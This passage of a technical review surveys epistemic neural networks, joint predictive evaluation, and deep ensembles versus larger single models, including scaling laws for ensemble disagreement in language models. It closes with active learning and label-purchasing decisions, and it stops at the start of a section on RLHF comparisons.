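An ordinary network can make a joint prediction only by multiplying its separate probabilities, which treats every label like a toss of the fair coin. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, define a broader class. The output of an epistemic neural network depends on the input x and on a random number or vector z, called the epistemic index. Its joint prediction for n inputs is

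p(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of [p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, z)]

Each product uses the same z for all the inputs, which links their labels. For the trick coin, a positive z could mean that every toss is heads, and a negative z that every toss is tails.

The joint log-loss is the negative log of the probability that the joint prediction gave to the observed labels. For one input, it is the ordinary NLL. After ten heads, it is 6.93 for the fair-coin prediction and 0.69 for the trick-coin prediction. If the tosses included both heads and tails, the trick-coin prediction would have an infinite loss, so the score also penalizes predicting a link between tosses when there is none.

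A deep ensemble is a special case in which z picks a member at random. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one gives each of two photographs a 0.9 probability of showing a terrier while the other gives each 0.1. The average is 0.5 for each photograph, but the probability that both show terriers is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the labels were independent. A Bayesian neural network is also a special case, in which z supplies the randomness for drawing weights from the posterior. Not every model of this kind is a Bayesian neural network, because z can change predictions in ways that no setting of the original network's weights could.

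Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions guarantee good decisions. Suppose a decision depends on n labels and its reward is between 0 and 1. If a model's expected joint log-loss is d above the lowest achievable, acting on its predictions lowers the expected reward by at most √(2d), which is 0.2 when d is 0.02. Good predictions for single inputs don't guarantee good decisions. Osband and colleagues give an example where a model has perfect probabilities for each input separately but chooses no better than at random.

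### How an epinet works

An ensemble needs many members to represent many possible combinations of labels. The epinet is a cheaper design, a small network added to an ordinary base network:

logits = base(x) + trained(h(x), z) + fixed(h(x), z)

Here h(x) is the base network's internal features, usually its last hidden layer, and z is a vector drawn at random from a normal distribution. The fixed part has random weights that never change. Gradients from the epinet stop at h(x), so training the epinet doesn't alter the base network's features. The base network can also be a model that has already been trained, with its weights frozen.

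Training uses the ordinary loss on single labels, averaged over several values of z. The fixed part initially makes the predictions vary with z. Because the training labels don't depend on z, the trained part learns to cancel this variation on the training data. Suppose the fixed part adds 2 to the terrier logit for one value of z and subtracts 2 for another. On an unfamiliar photograph, the trained part might reduce each shift by only 0.5, leaving +1.5 and −1.5. If the base network gives terrier and husky equal logits, terrier's probability is 0.82 for one z and 0.18 for the other. The average is still 0.5, but the probability that two copies of the photograph are both labelled terrier is 0.35 instead of 0.25.

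Osband and colleagues prove that for linear regression, a version of this training that also adds z-dependent noise to the training labels approaches exact Bayesian inference as z gets longer. The proof doesn't cover classification or deep networks.

The base network needs to run only once per input, since only the epinet uses z. In the ImageNet experiments, a thousand passes through the epinet took less than half of the whole network's arithmetic.

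### Similar single predictions, different joint ones

The Neural Testbed consists of artificial problems with two-number inputs and two labels. Small random networks generate the labels, so researchers can calculate how far each prediction is from the best one anyone could make with full knowledge of the generating network. These are some of the results, averaged over training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples:

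| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Excess loss, one input | Excess joint loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with fixed random parts | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin dynamics | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

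The methods perform almost equally well on single inputs, but two of them, neither of which is an ordinary deep ensemble, are much better at joint prediction. Adding a fixed random part, like the one in the epinet, to each ensemble member cut the ensemble's joint loss by a quarter, and the benefit came mainly when training data were scarce. Langevin dynamics did best but took orders of magnitude more computation.

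Osband and colleagues then used most of these methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 options with unknown rewards. At each step, the system drew one model at random from the method's approximate posterior and took the option that model rated best, a strategy called Thompson sampling. Methods with better joint scores lost much less reward over 50,000 choices. Single-input scores had no significant correlation with lost reward.

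On an extended version of the testbed, an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, though the whole model was less than twice the size of one member.

### Choosing inputs that test the links

With realistic inputs, a randomly drawn batch rarely tests whether a model captures how labels depend on each other. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and a tester draws ten at random, putting each one back, the chance of drawing any coin more than once is about 4%. A model that treats all tosses as independent therefore gets nearly the best possible score, even though it would never learn from a coin's past tosses. In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 inputs couldn't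 clearly separate the best model from one that always predicted 50%.

Testing a model on ten tosses of one coin has the opposite problem. A model that assumes every coin in the bag has the same bias would get a perfect score, but it would be useless for choosing between coins.

Osband and colleagues' solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and then draws the whole batch, usually of ten, from those two. A good model has to link its predictions for repeats of the same input without linking its predictions for the two different inputs too strongly. On ten real datasets, including CIFAR-10, tuned methods again did about equally well on single inputs but very differently on joint predictions. The methods' joint scores had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on the artificial problems. Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and accept that a model could do well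 on pairs of inputs but badly on larger groups.

### Epinets on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues froze convolutional networks with 50 to 200 layers and trained an epinet on each for 9 epochs, versus 90 for the base networks. They also trained 100 separate 50-layer networks to build ensembles. The epinets barely changed classification error or NLL, but their joint log-loss was far lower than the 100-member ensemble's, with fewer parameters than two of its members. The abstract claims an advantage over ensembles of "hundreds or more" members, but 100 was the largest size tested.

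Larger base networks improved the joint score much less than the epinet did, so on this score a moderately larger single model did not replace an explicit uncertainty method. But these base networks were trained only on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show what broad pretraining would do.

Among the other methods, the heteroscedastic last layer came close to the 100-member ensemble. Osband and colleagues note that this layer can be written as a kind of epinet. The best Plex image model uses this layer, so it may have improved in ways that single-input scores don't measure.

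The ImageNet comparison has two weaknesses. Its ensembles lacked the fixed random parts that had helped them greatly on the artificial problems, so they were not the strongest available. Also, each photograph has one fixed label, which all its repeats share, so a model gets a far better score just because its predictions treat every photograph as unambiguous. Suppose a model gives the true label of each of two photographs a probability of 0.5, and each photograph appears five times in the batch. Treating the ten labels as independent gives a joint log-loss of 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. Drawing one label per photograph and repeating it five times gives 2 × 0.69 = 1.4.

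ImageNet therefore can't show whether an epinet distinguishes ambiguity from ignorance, but the artificial problems can, because an input that appears twice in them may get two different labels. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit exact repeats, and they ran a second test in which they randomly cropped and flipped each copy. The epinet kept its large lead, but the copies still shared one label.

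### Joint predictions under shift

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the same epinets, without retraining, on three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a 50-layer network misclassified them. ImageNet-C contains corrupted images, and ImageNet-O contains images of objects from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The largest ensemble had 30 members.

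On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the epinets had much lower joint log-loss than either the base networks or the ensembles, but their scores on single predictions were close to the base networks'. Accuracy was about the same, and it stayed below 10% on ImageNet-A. Calibration was slightly better on both datasets. NLL improved slightly on ImageNet-A, though a larger base network gave a similar gain, and was no better on ImageNet-C.

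The large joint gains don't require better recognition of the shifted images. If a model gives the true label of each of two photographs a probability of only 0.05, its log loss on ten labels for copies of those photographs is 10 × 3.0 = 30 when it treats the labels as independent. When it gives every copy of a photograph the same label, the loss falls to 2 × 3.0 = 6, though the probability of each true label is still 0.05. The worse a model's single predictions are, the more it can gain by linking the copies.

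ImageNet-O tests whether models can detect unfamiliar objects. The epinet did better than its base network, which did better than the ensemble, but even the epinet was only slightly better than guessing. On average, the base networks and ensembles were more confident about unfamiliar objects than familiar ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that the epinet needs a stronger prior, for example from training on altered images, to allow for inputs unlike its training data.

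The ensembles' calibration on ImageNet-C also got worse as members were added, which was unexpected because Ovadia and colleagues had found ensembles especially well calibrated on corrupted images. The networks had been trained with label smoothing, which gives wrong labels a small share of the target probability, so they may have been underconfident before averaging lowered their confidence further. Consistent with this, sharpening the ensembles' predictions helped those with more than three members.

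### Choosing data for a language model

Fine-tuning gives a more practical test, because estimates of where a model lacks knowledge can be used to choose which examples to label. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) added an epinet to BERT and fine-tuned it on eight language tasks. At each step they drew 40 unlabelled examples and trained on the four whose predicted probabilities varied most with z. This variance is the same quantity that Abe and colleagues measured across ensemble members.

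On average, this took half as many labels to match ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. The baseline was strong, since the researchers tuned it separately for each amount of data and picked its best training step in hindsight. Choosing examples by the entropy of an ordinary BERT's predictions sometimes helped, but on the largest task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it never reached the baseline's full-data performance. Osband and colleagues suggest that this method favours ambiguous examples, from which the model learns little.

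The epinet helped by choosing which data to train on. With ordinary training on randomly chosen data, BERT had essentially the same accuracy with an epinet as without one. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed, but they took more computation. On the sentence task, the epinet beat the baseline even when the researchers chose examples by the entropy of its averaged predictions, so separating ignorance from ambiguity explains only part of the gain. These tasks had few noisy labels, which makes the two kinds of uncertainty hard to tell apart. None of the tests involved dataset shift.

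### Use by other groups

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group at DeepMind. Outside that group, Mühlematter and colleagues combined a vision transformer with 16 epinets, each with its own fixed random part.

Others have used epinets for problems where data are scarce. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) adds one to a Meta system that recommends new content, which has little viewing history. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses one to choose training examples, and *E-PINNs* (2025) applies the idea to networks that solve physical equations. *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) attaches an epinet to Llama-2 and tests whether this reduces false statements.

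Other methods can supply joint predictions. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the usual Laplace approximation is a Gaussian process, so it already links the labels of different inputs.

### When one probability is enough

Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, object to treating joint scores as better in general. A joint log-loss is a sum of single-label losses in which the model learns from each label before predicting the next:

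joint log-loss = loss on y₁ + loss on y₂ given y₁ + loss on y₃ given y₁ and y₂ + …

For the trick coin, the first toss has a loss of 0.69 and the next nine have none, because the first toss reveals how the others will land. The score therefore measures how well a model would do if it kept learning. A fixed model that labels one photograph at a time doesn't learn from earlier ones, so Kirsch and colleagues recommend the ordinary single-input loss for it. Wen and colleagues also accept that accurate single predictions are enough for some applications.

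Joint predictions can matter even for a fixed model if one decision depends on many outcomes. Suppose a clinic has 100 retina scans from a new camera, each with a 10% probability of disease, and must decide how many specialist appointments to reserve. If the outcomes are independent, the number of patients with disease has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. But suppose instead that the true rate among these patients is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 8.5, so the clinic needs to reserve many more appointments. Dataset shift can easily correlate outcomes in this way, because the same unfamiliar camera affects every scan. The other main uses of joint predictions involve learning, such as choosing which examples to label or which human feedback to collect.

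Kirsch and colleagues also doubt that dyadic sampling is a demanding enough test, because it checks learning about only two inputs at a time. They tried a harder one on MNIST digits. They drew 10,000 networks from a dropout model and gave more weight to those that had predicted five newly labelled digits well. With accurate joint predictions, this reweighting should work about as well as retraining on the new digits. These are the changes in accuracy compared with ignoring the new labels:

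| New digits | Reweighting | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | −5.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Chosen at random | 0.0 points | +1.8 points |

The reweighting failed most badly on the informative digits. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that even 10,000 samples cover too little of the space of possible weights. They expect deep ensembles to have the same problem sooner, because a few new labels can rule out most of their members.

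## As models grow, is a budget better spent on one model or on several?

An epinet adds little to a network's size, but each extra member of a deep ensemble uses parameters and compute that could go into a larger model instead. Abe and colleagues found little reason to prefer an ensemble to a single model that performs equally well, but that finding doesn't show which of the two needs fewer resources to reach a given performance. For the Plex transformers, Tran and colleagues found that one larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones at about the same compute. Earlier studies of convolutional networks had found the reverse.

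*When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reported that ensembles could be more accurate than single networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with less computation per prediction. The gap widened as the networks grew, especially near the largest size that the dataset could support. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) found the same for the largest networks in several ImageNet families, but a single model was better among small networks. The paper suggests this may be because a small network's errors come largely from bias, which every training run shares, while a large network's errors come more from variance between runs, which averaging reduces.

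*Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) extended the comparison from accuracy to selective prediction and the detection of unfamiliar images. It also reduced the compute an ensemble needs by running its members one after another and stopping early when possible. In selective prediction, the second network matters most for images whose confidence is close to the threshold for accepting an answer. If the second network runs only on the 15% of images just above the threshold and the 15% just below it, the average image takes 1.3 times the compute of one network instead of twice as much.

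With this method, two EfficientNet-B2 networks gave answers for about as many ImageNet images at a 5% error rate as one EfficientNet-B4, a larger network from the same family, with less than 30% of the compute. Part of the saving comes from not running the second network on easy images, and a small network followed by a larger one could save compute the same way. But ordinary ensembles were also more efficient than larger networks at high compute, and they improved results on out-of-distribution data more reliably. All these networks were convolutional and trained only on ImageNet, so the results don't show what happens after broad pretraining.

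### Disagreement can fall when nothing has been learned

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives a reason to be careful about inferring that averaging large networks is pointless when they hardly disagree. Suppose that many networks estimate the probability that a photograph shows a terrier, and their estimates have a variance of 0.04. If the networks are averaged in groups of four, the variance between the averages is 0.01. The other 0.03 is variance within the groups, which comparing the averages leaves out. As the groups grow, the disagreement between their averages approaches zero on every photograph, however unfamiliar.

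Kirsch took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and treated them first as 24 separate ensemble members, then averaged them in larger and larger groups and treated each average as one member. Although the networks themselves stayed the same, the members' disagreement on photographs of house numbers fell steadily as the groups grew, and it slowly became less useful for identifying those photographs as unfamiliar.

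Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts like an ensemble internally, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In an experiment with MNIST digits, the members of ten-network ensembles disagreed less as the networks became wider, even on photographs of clothing, though accuracy hardly changed. Yet disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks, so it can still rank inputs well when it is small.

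Kirsch looked for the hidden members by training masks that each selected part of one wide network. The ten sub-networks' predictions differed nearly as much as those of ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the training rewarded differences between the masks, so this doesn't show that the original network was averaging ten distinct predictors. The original network's probabilities were also better for detecting clothing than the sub-networks' average.

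Results with pretrained image models were mixed. These models usually average over the regions of an image before predicting, but Kirsch made a separate prediction from each region. Disagreement between these predictions was often a useful guide to accuracy, but calibration was worse for the convolutional networks before temperature scaling. The predictions may also disagree simply because the object is in one corner of the image. Kirsch says the experiments are consistent with implicit ensembling but don't prove it.

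Theory gives a related reason for ensemble members to disagree less as they grow. Under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks with the same architecture all learn the same function, whatever their random starting weights. Dern and colleagues proved a similar result for random feature models. The shared function may still be wrong.

In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how disagreement changes with model size and the amount of training data. They found that it often follows a power law, so each doubling changes it by the same percentage. For vision transformers with Monte Carlo dropout, the exponent for model size was less than 0.2 in magnitude, so doubling the parameters lowered the measured epistemic uncertainty by less than 13% (2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87).

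The trends differed with other methods. In convolutional networks, measured epistemic uncertainty rose with model size under the IVON optimizer and stayed roughly flat with dropout. More training data usually lowered it, on both ordinary and corrupted images, but raised it in networks trained with an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss. In Phi-2, a pretrained language model with a Laplace approximation over its LoRA weights, epistemic uncertainty stayed flat regardless of the amount of fine-tuning data. Rosso and colleagues suspect that pretraining on so much data left any further change too small to detect.

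They conclude that large datasets are typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. That is plausible, but these trends depend heavily on the measure of uncertainty used. Comparing the loss of one model with that of several is a more direct way to decide how to spend a budget.

### When there is more compute than data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for language models with little training text. They anticipated a text shortage because pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows about 3%. They trained most of their models on only 200 million tokens of text, repeated many times.

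A large model easily overfits so little text. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues therefore tuned each model's learning rate, number of passes and weight decay, and the largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. After this tuning, the loss fell smoothly with size:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions, and the loss is the average NLL per token. By this formula, no single model trained in this way could get below 3.43, however large it was. The loss of an ensemble also approached a limit as members were added. (Lobacheva and colleagues had shown in 2020 that deep ensembles follow power laws.) In this table, the top figure is the best measured result and the others are limits estimated from fitted curves:

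| Method | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model, usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned | 3.43 |
| Unlimited members of 300 million parameters, each tuned to work alone | 3.34 |
| Unlimited members of 300 million parameters, tuned to work together | 3.27 |
| Unlimited members of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Three members, with 900 million parameters in total, beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. But the members had to be large enough. An ensemble of 150-million-parameter models would have stayed above that limit no matter how many members it had.

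Ensembles worked best with roughly twice as many passes through the data and half as much weight decay as was best for a model used alone. These settings make each member overfit more, but the members overfit in different ways, so averaging their predictions removes much of the resulting error.

This result differs from the theory of random feature models, in which ensembles have little advantage once regularization is tuned. One possible reason is that language models learn their own features. Kim and colleagues cite a theory in which several features could each predict the answer, but a single network tends to learn only some of them. Separately trained networks learn different ones, so averaging their predictions uses more of the features.

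The ordinary method would need about 5.2 times as much text to reach the estimated limit of 3.17. To match the models that Kim and colleagues actually trained, it would need 3.75 times as much text for five models of 1.4 billion parameters and 2.09 times as much for one such model.

An ensemble can also be useful for training a single model that then makes predictions without it. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained in the regular way. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and needed an eighth of the compute for each prediction. Its loss was also lower than the 3.43 estimated for a regularly trained single model of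 unlimited size. When one model generated the text instead of eight, the new model's loss was about 3.43.

A test with a pretrained model gave similar results. Kim and colleagues continued training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 30.6% with an earlier project's settings, 35.8% with better settings and repeated data, and 40.6% with an ensemble of eight. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the earlier settings scored 39.2%. About half of the ensemble's improvement came from training a single model better. The comparison did not include a larger pretrained model.

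These experiments measured loss and accuracy, not calibration or performance under a controlled dataset shift. The assumption that data is scarce also matters, because a developer with unused text could use the extra compute to train on it.

### The error that all members share

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), by Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, covers the case where data are not so limited. It starts from the fact that no language model can reduce its loss to zero, because the text so far doesn't fully determine the next word. Let E be this irreducible loss. The rest of a model's loss is reducible, and for an ensemble it splits into two parts:

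average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first bracket is the loss that averaging removes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the spread, or the visible part, because it can be calculated from the members' disagreement. The second bracket is the error left after averaging, which is invisible because it can't be detected from that disagreement. Members can share an error because they are all too small or because they learned from the same data in the same way.

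The equation only adds and subtracts the ensemble's loss. To connect the first bracket to disagreement, the researchers average log probabilities instead of probabilities, as Kim and colleagues also did. For S members, the ensemble's probability for a word y is

q(y) = (1/Z) × [q₁(y) × … × q_S(y)]^(1/S)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the negative log of both sides gives

ensemble loss = average member loss + log Z

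The spread is therefore −log Z. It is zero when all members agree and positive otherwise, and it doesn't depend on which word comes next.

For example, suppose one member gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each word 0.5. Then Z is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894, the ensemble's probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the spread is 0.112. If the true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the members have an average reducible loss of 0.256. Averaging removes 0.112 of it, or 44%, and leaves 0.144. If both members had given 0.75 and 0.25, the ensemble's reducible loss would still be 0.144, but the members wouldn't disagree, so the spread would give no sign of the error.

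All of a model's reducible loss counts as epistemic uncertainty only if the model is calibrated. For a calibrated model, that loss measures the information in the preceding text that the model fails to use. Pretrained language models seem to be approximately calibrated. Across 45 public models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that flexible recalibration lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. They tested the models before task-specific fine-tuning, which often makes language models overconfident.

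### Disagreement shrinks more slowly than shared error

To measure both parts, the researchers used public families of language models with several training runs per size, along with small models of their own that predict text one character at a time. They scored the models mainly on web pages from August 2026, which most of them could not have seen in training. The Qwen ensembles are an exception, since each pairs models from two generations that were trained on different data.

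Both parts followed approximate power laws. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies a quantity by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, if its exponent is 0.2, and by 0.50 if its exponent is 0.3.

| Model family | Exponent, visible part | Exponent, invisible part | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 12% to 23% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 10% to 20% |
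| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 11% to 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 17% to 42% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 11% to 25% |
| Character models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 11% to 14% |

In every family, the invisible part of the error fell faster than the visible part. (Pythia's visible exponent is 0.138 when the fit includes its two smallest models.) Disagreement can therefore shrink while accounting for a growing share of the remaining error. In the Delphi family, disagreement fell by 48% between the 447-million-parameter and 9.7-billion-parameter models, from 0.031 to 0.016 per byte of text. But the members' estimated reducible loss fell by 66%, so the visible share rose from 9% to 14%. The larger Delphi models also had more training data, so size alone did not cause the change.

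These shares depend on E, which nobody can measure directly. It can't be higher than the lowest loss that any model has achieved, which was 0.334 per byte in these tests. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 by extending the fitted curves, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The effect on the visible share for Delphi is large:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Visible share, 447 million | Visible share, 9.7 billion |
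|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The visible share rises with model size for all plausible values of the irreducible loss, E, but only slightly for the lowest ones. It would fall if E were zero, which is not realistic for natural text. The spread itself doesn't depend on E, so its slow decline is much better established than the growth in its share.

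Disagreement among members also became a better guide to individual errors. The researchers estimated the members' error at each position in a text by comparing their predictions with those of a stronger model. For the largest ensembles in the four public groups, disagreement explained between 27% and 54% of the variation in this estimate, while the entropy of a single member explained between 10% and 27%. For the small character models, entropy explained more than disagreement did. The test misses any mistakes that the stronger model shares with the members.

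### How large would the models have to be?

An ensemble beats a larger single model when its spread is greater than the improvement that the larger model achieves over an average member. Suppose S members with N parameters each compete with one model that has S × N parameters and reads the same text. If spread is c/N^γ for an unlimited ensemble and a single model's size-dependent loss is a/N^η, the ensemble wins when

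(1 − 1/S) × c/N^γ > a × (1 − S^(−η))/N^η

Here 1 − 1/S adjusts the spread for the limited number of members. Because η is larger than γ, the right side falls faster as N grows, so the ensemble eventually does better if both power laws continue to hold.

The size at which this happens is very sensitive to the fitted numbers. Suppose N is in billions, c is 0.02, γ is 0.15, a is 0.10 and η is 0.30. At one billion parameters per member, averaging a pair gains 0.010, while doubling the size of one model gains 0.019. The pair overtakes the larger model at about 67 billion parameters per member. Raising a from 0.10 to 0.12 moves the crossover to about 224 billion.

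In a fairer comparison at equal training compute, the single model would also be trained on more text. With four times the budget of one member, the best choice is roughly a model with twice as many parameters trained on twice as much text. This makes the single model harder to beat, so the crossover comes later.

The predictions from real models are correspondingly imprecise. With the same training text, a pair of Pythia models would overtake one model of twice the size at between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide models at equal training compute, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about E, and they extrapolate far beyond the models used in the fits.

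On ordinary web text, most of the ensembles tested still had a higher loss than a larger single model with the same budget, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. In one comparison, a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a loss of 0.5594 per byte, while a single model with 759 million parameters trained on the same amount of text had a higher loss of 0.5650. A model with 598 million parameters trained on 24% more text used the same total compute as the pair and tied with it. The larger models were intermediate checkpoints whose learning rates had not been lowered for these budgets, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

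Ensembles did better on specialized material, such as folk tunes in text notation, chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked mathematical proofs. Their members disagreed more there, sometimes several times as much as on web text, and many ensembles beat the single model at the same budget. Xia and Bouganis similarly found that ensembling gave more reliable gains on out-of-distribution images. But there were only 32 test passages for each kind of material, and the models may have seen similar material in pretraining.

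Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that their results go against the spirit of Abe and colleagues' argument. But Abe and colleagues compared models that performed equally well, while the scaling laws suggest that a single model may come to need more compute than an ensemble to reach the same loss. The laws weaken the claim that one model always suffices at equal compute, but they don't yet overturn it for ordinary text.

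The laws also imply that near agreement among large models doesn't show that they have little left to learn or that one of them is enough. At a visible share of 14%, even an ensemble with unlimited members would leave 86% of the reducible loss in place. Removing most of the remaining error would then require better models or more data, and the members' agreement couldn't be used to estimate its size. Because all these comparisons use average loss, they can't show whether an ensemble or a larger model would have better calibrated probabilities on a particular shifted dataset.

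### Members that share early training

Developers could reduce the cost of an ensemble by training one model partway and then continuing it several times with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with character models of up to 170 million parameters. Compared with fully separate training, the share of the spread that a pair lost was approximately

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

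| Training shared | Training compute saved for a pair | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

Sharing even a little early training is therefore a poor choice for anyone who wants ensemble members to disagree. The formula comes from only four branching points, with one starting model at each size, and it fails when members share all of their training. It gives a loss of 86% of the spread in that case, but the members are identical and lose all of it. At the latest branching point, after 62.5% of training, pairs of larger models kept up to 38% of their spread, more than most pairs of smaller models, so the loss may be less severe in very large models.

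In pairs that branched late, rewarding the members for disagreeing raised the spread to 2.3–2.7 times its previous level, but higher losses for the individual members cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain. Abe and colleagues had found something similar in large image classifiers.

LoRA reduced disagreement further. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze a model after 62.5% of its training and continued with separate LoRA corrections, pairs of the resulting models had only 9% to 18% of the spread of independently trained pairs. Averaging two such models gave a higher loss than continuing to train one model in full. Mühlematter and colleagues found that LoRA members disagreed more than fully fine-tuned ones, but they made a different comparison. Their members all started from one finished checkpoint and then learned a new classification task, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared LoRA models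 with models pretrained separately from the beginning.

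## Which decisions still gain from explicit uncertainty estimates?

Many decisions need only a single accurate probability. Suppose a clinic uses a model to read retina scans. A wrong reading costs $200, and sending a scan to a specialist costs $20. If the model is right with probability p, trusting it costs 200 × (1 − p) on average, so the clinic should use the specialist whenever p is below 0.9. The reason for the doubt makes no difference, but the accuracy of p does. If a model is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time, trusting it costs $40 per scan. A better-calibrated single model would fix this. (Tran and colleagues' retina tests add a warning, since some mistakes there were among the models' most confident answers.)

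Now suppose the model's confidence is 0.6 both on badly blurred scans and on sharp scans from a new camera. The clinic expects 1,000 more scans of each kind and can buy 100 training labels for one kind. Each label costs $60 because three specialists have to agree on it.

| | Blurred scans | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability after training on 100 labels | 0.6 | 0.95 |
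| Cost of the next 1,000 scans without labels | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost with labels, including the labels | $26,000 | $16,000 |

Buying labels would lose the clinic $6,000 on the blurred scans and save it $4,000 on the new camera, even though the model is equally confident on both. To decide where to buy labels, the clinic has to estimate how much they would improve the predictions. Disagreement within an ensemble can help with that estimate, but the clinic also needs to know how many scans to expect. If only 500 more scans were coming from the new camera, the labels would cost $1,000 more than they save.

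### Which labels to buy

A standard active learning method, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), picks the inputs on which several predictions disagree most, as measured by the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Simpler methods need only one model and pick the inputs with the lowest confidence or the smallest margin between the two most probable labels.

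*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) includes a comparison in which simple methods did at least as well as BALD. Final accuracy was 61.9% with random choices, 62.8% with BALD, and 63.4% with either lowest confidence or smallest margin. A method that combines small margins with clustering did best, at 64.3%. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) got its best results by choosing low-confidence examples, across several datasets and networks including DINOv2, but it compared only methods based on confidence.

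Low confidence is a poor guide to which examples to label when many are hopelessly ambiguous, like the blurred scans, but BALD takes more computation because it needs several predictions for every candidate. When Samplawski and colleagues applied Bayesian LoRA methods to active learning, scoring the candidates was the main bottleneck, so they scored only 1,000 random examples in each round and chose ten of those to label.

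Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can mislead even a strong pretrained model. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) studies decisions about which measurement to take next, such as which medical test to order. It uses pretrained models that make predictions from a new table of data without further training. If past patients rarely had a certain test, the model may stay uncertain after seeing the result simply because it has few examples of that test.

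Suppose one plausible model gives a 0.95 probability of disease after a positive result and another gives 0.05. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the test would nearly settle the diagnosis if the clinic knew which model was right. Averaging the predictions gives 0.5, with an entropy of one bit, which makes the test look useless. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore score a test by the average of the plausible models' entropies. This consistently reduced errors in estimating the value of different testing policies.

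### Which responses people should compare

The strongest evidence for explicit uncertainty estimates comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes language models on people's preferences. People choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Human comparisons are expensive, so it helps to show people informative pairs.

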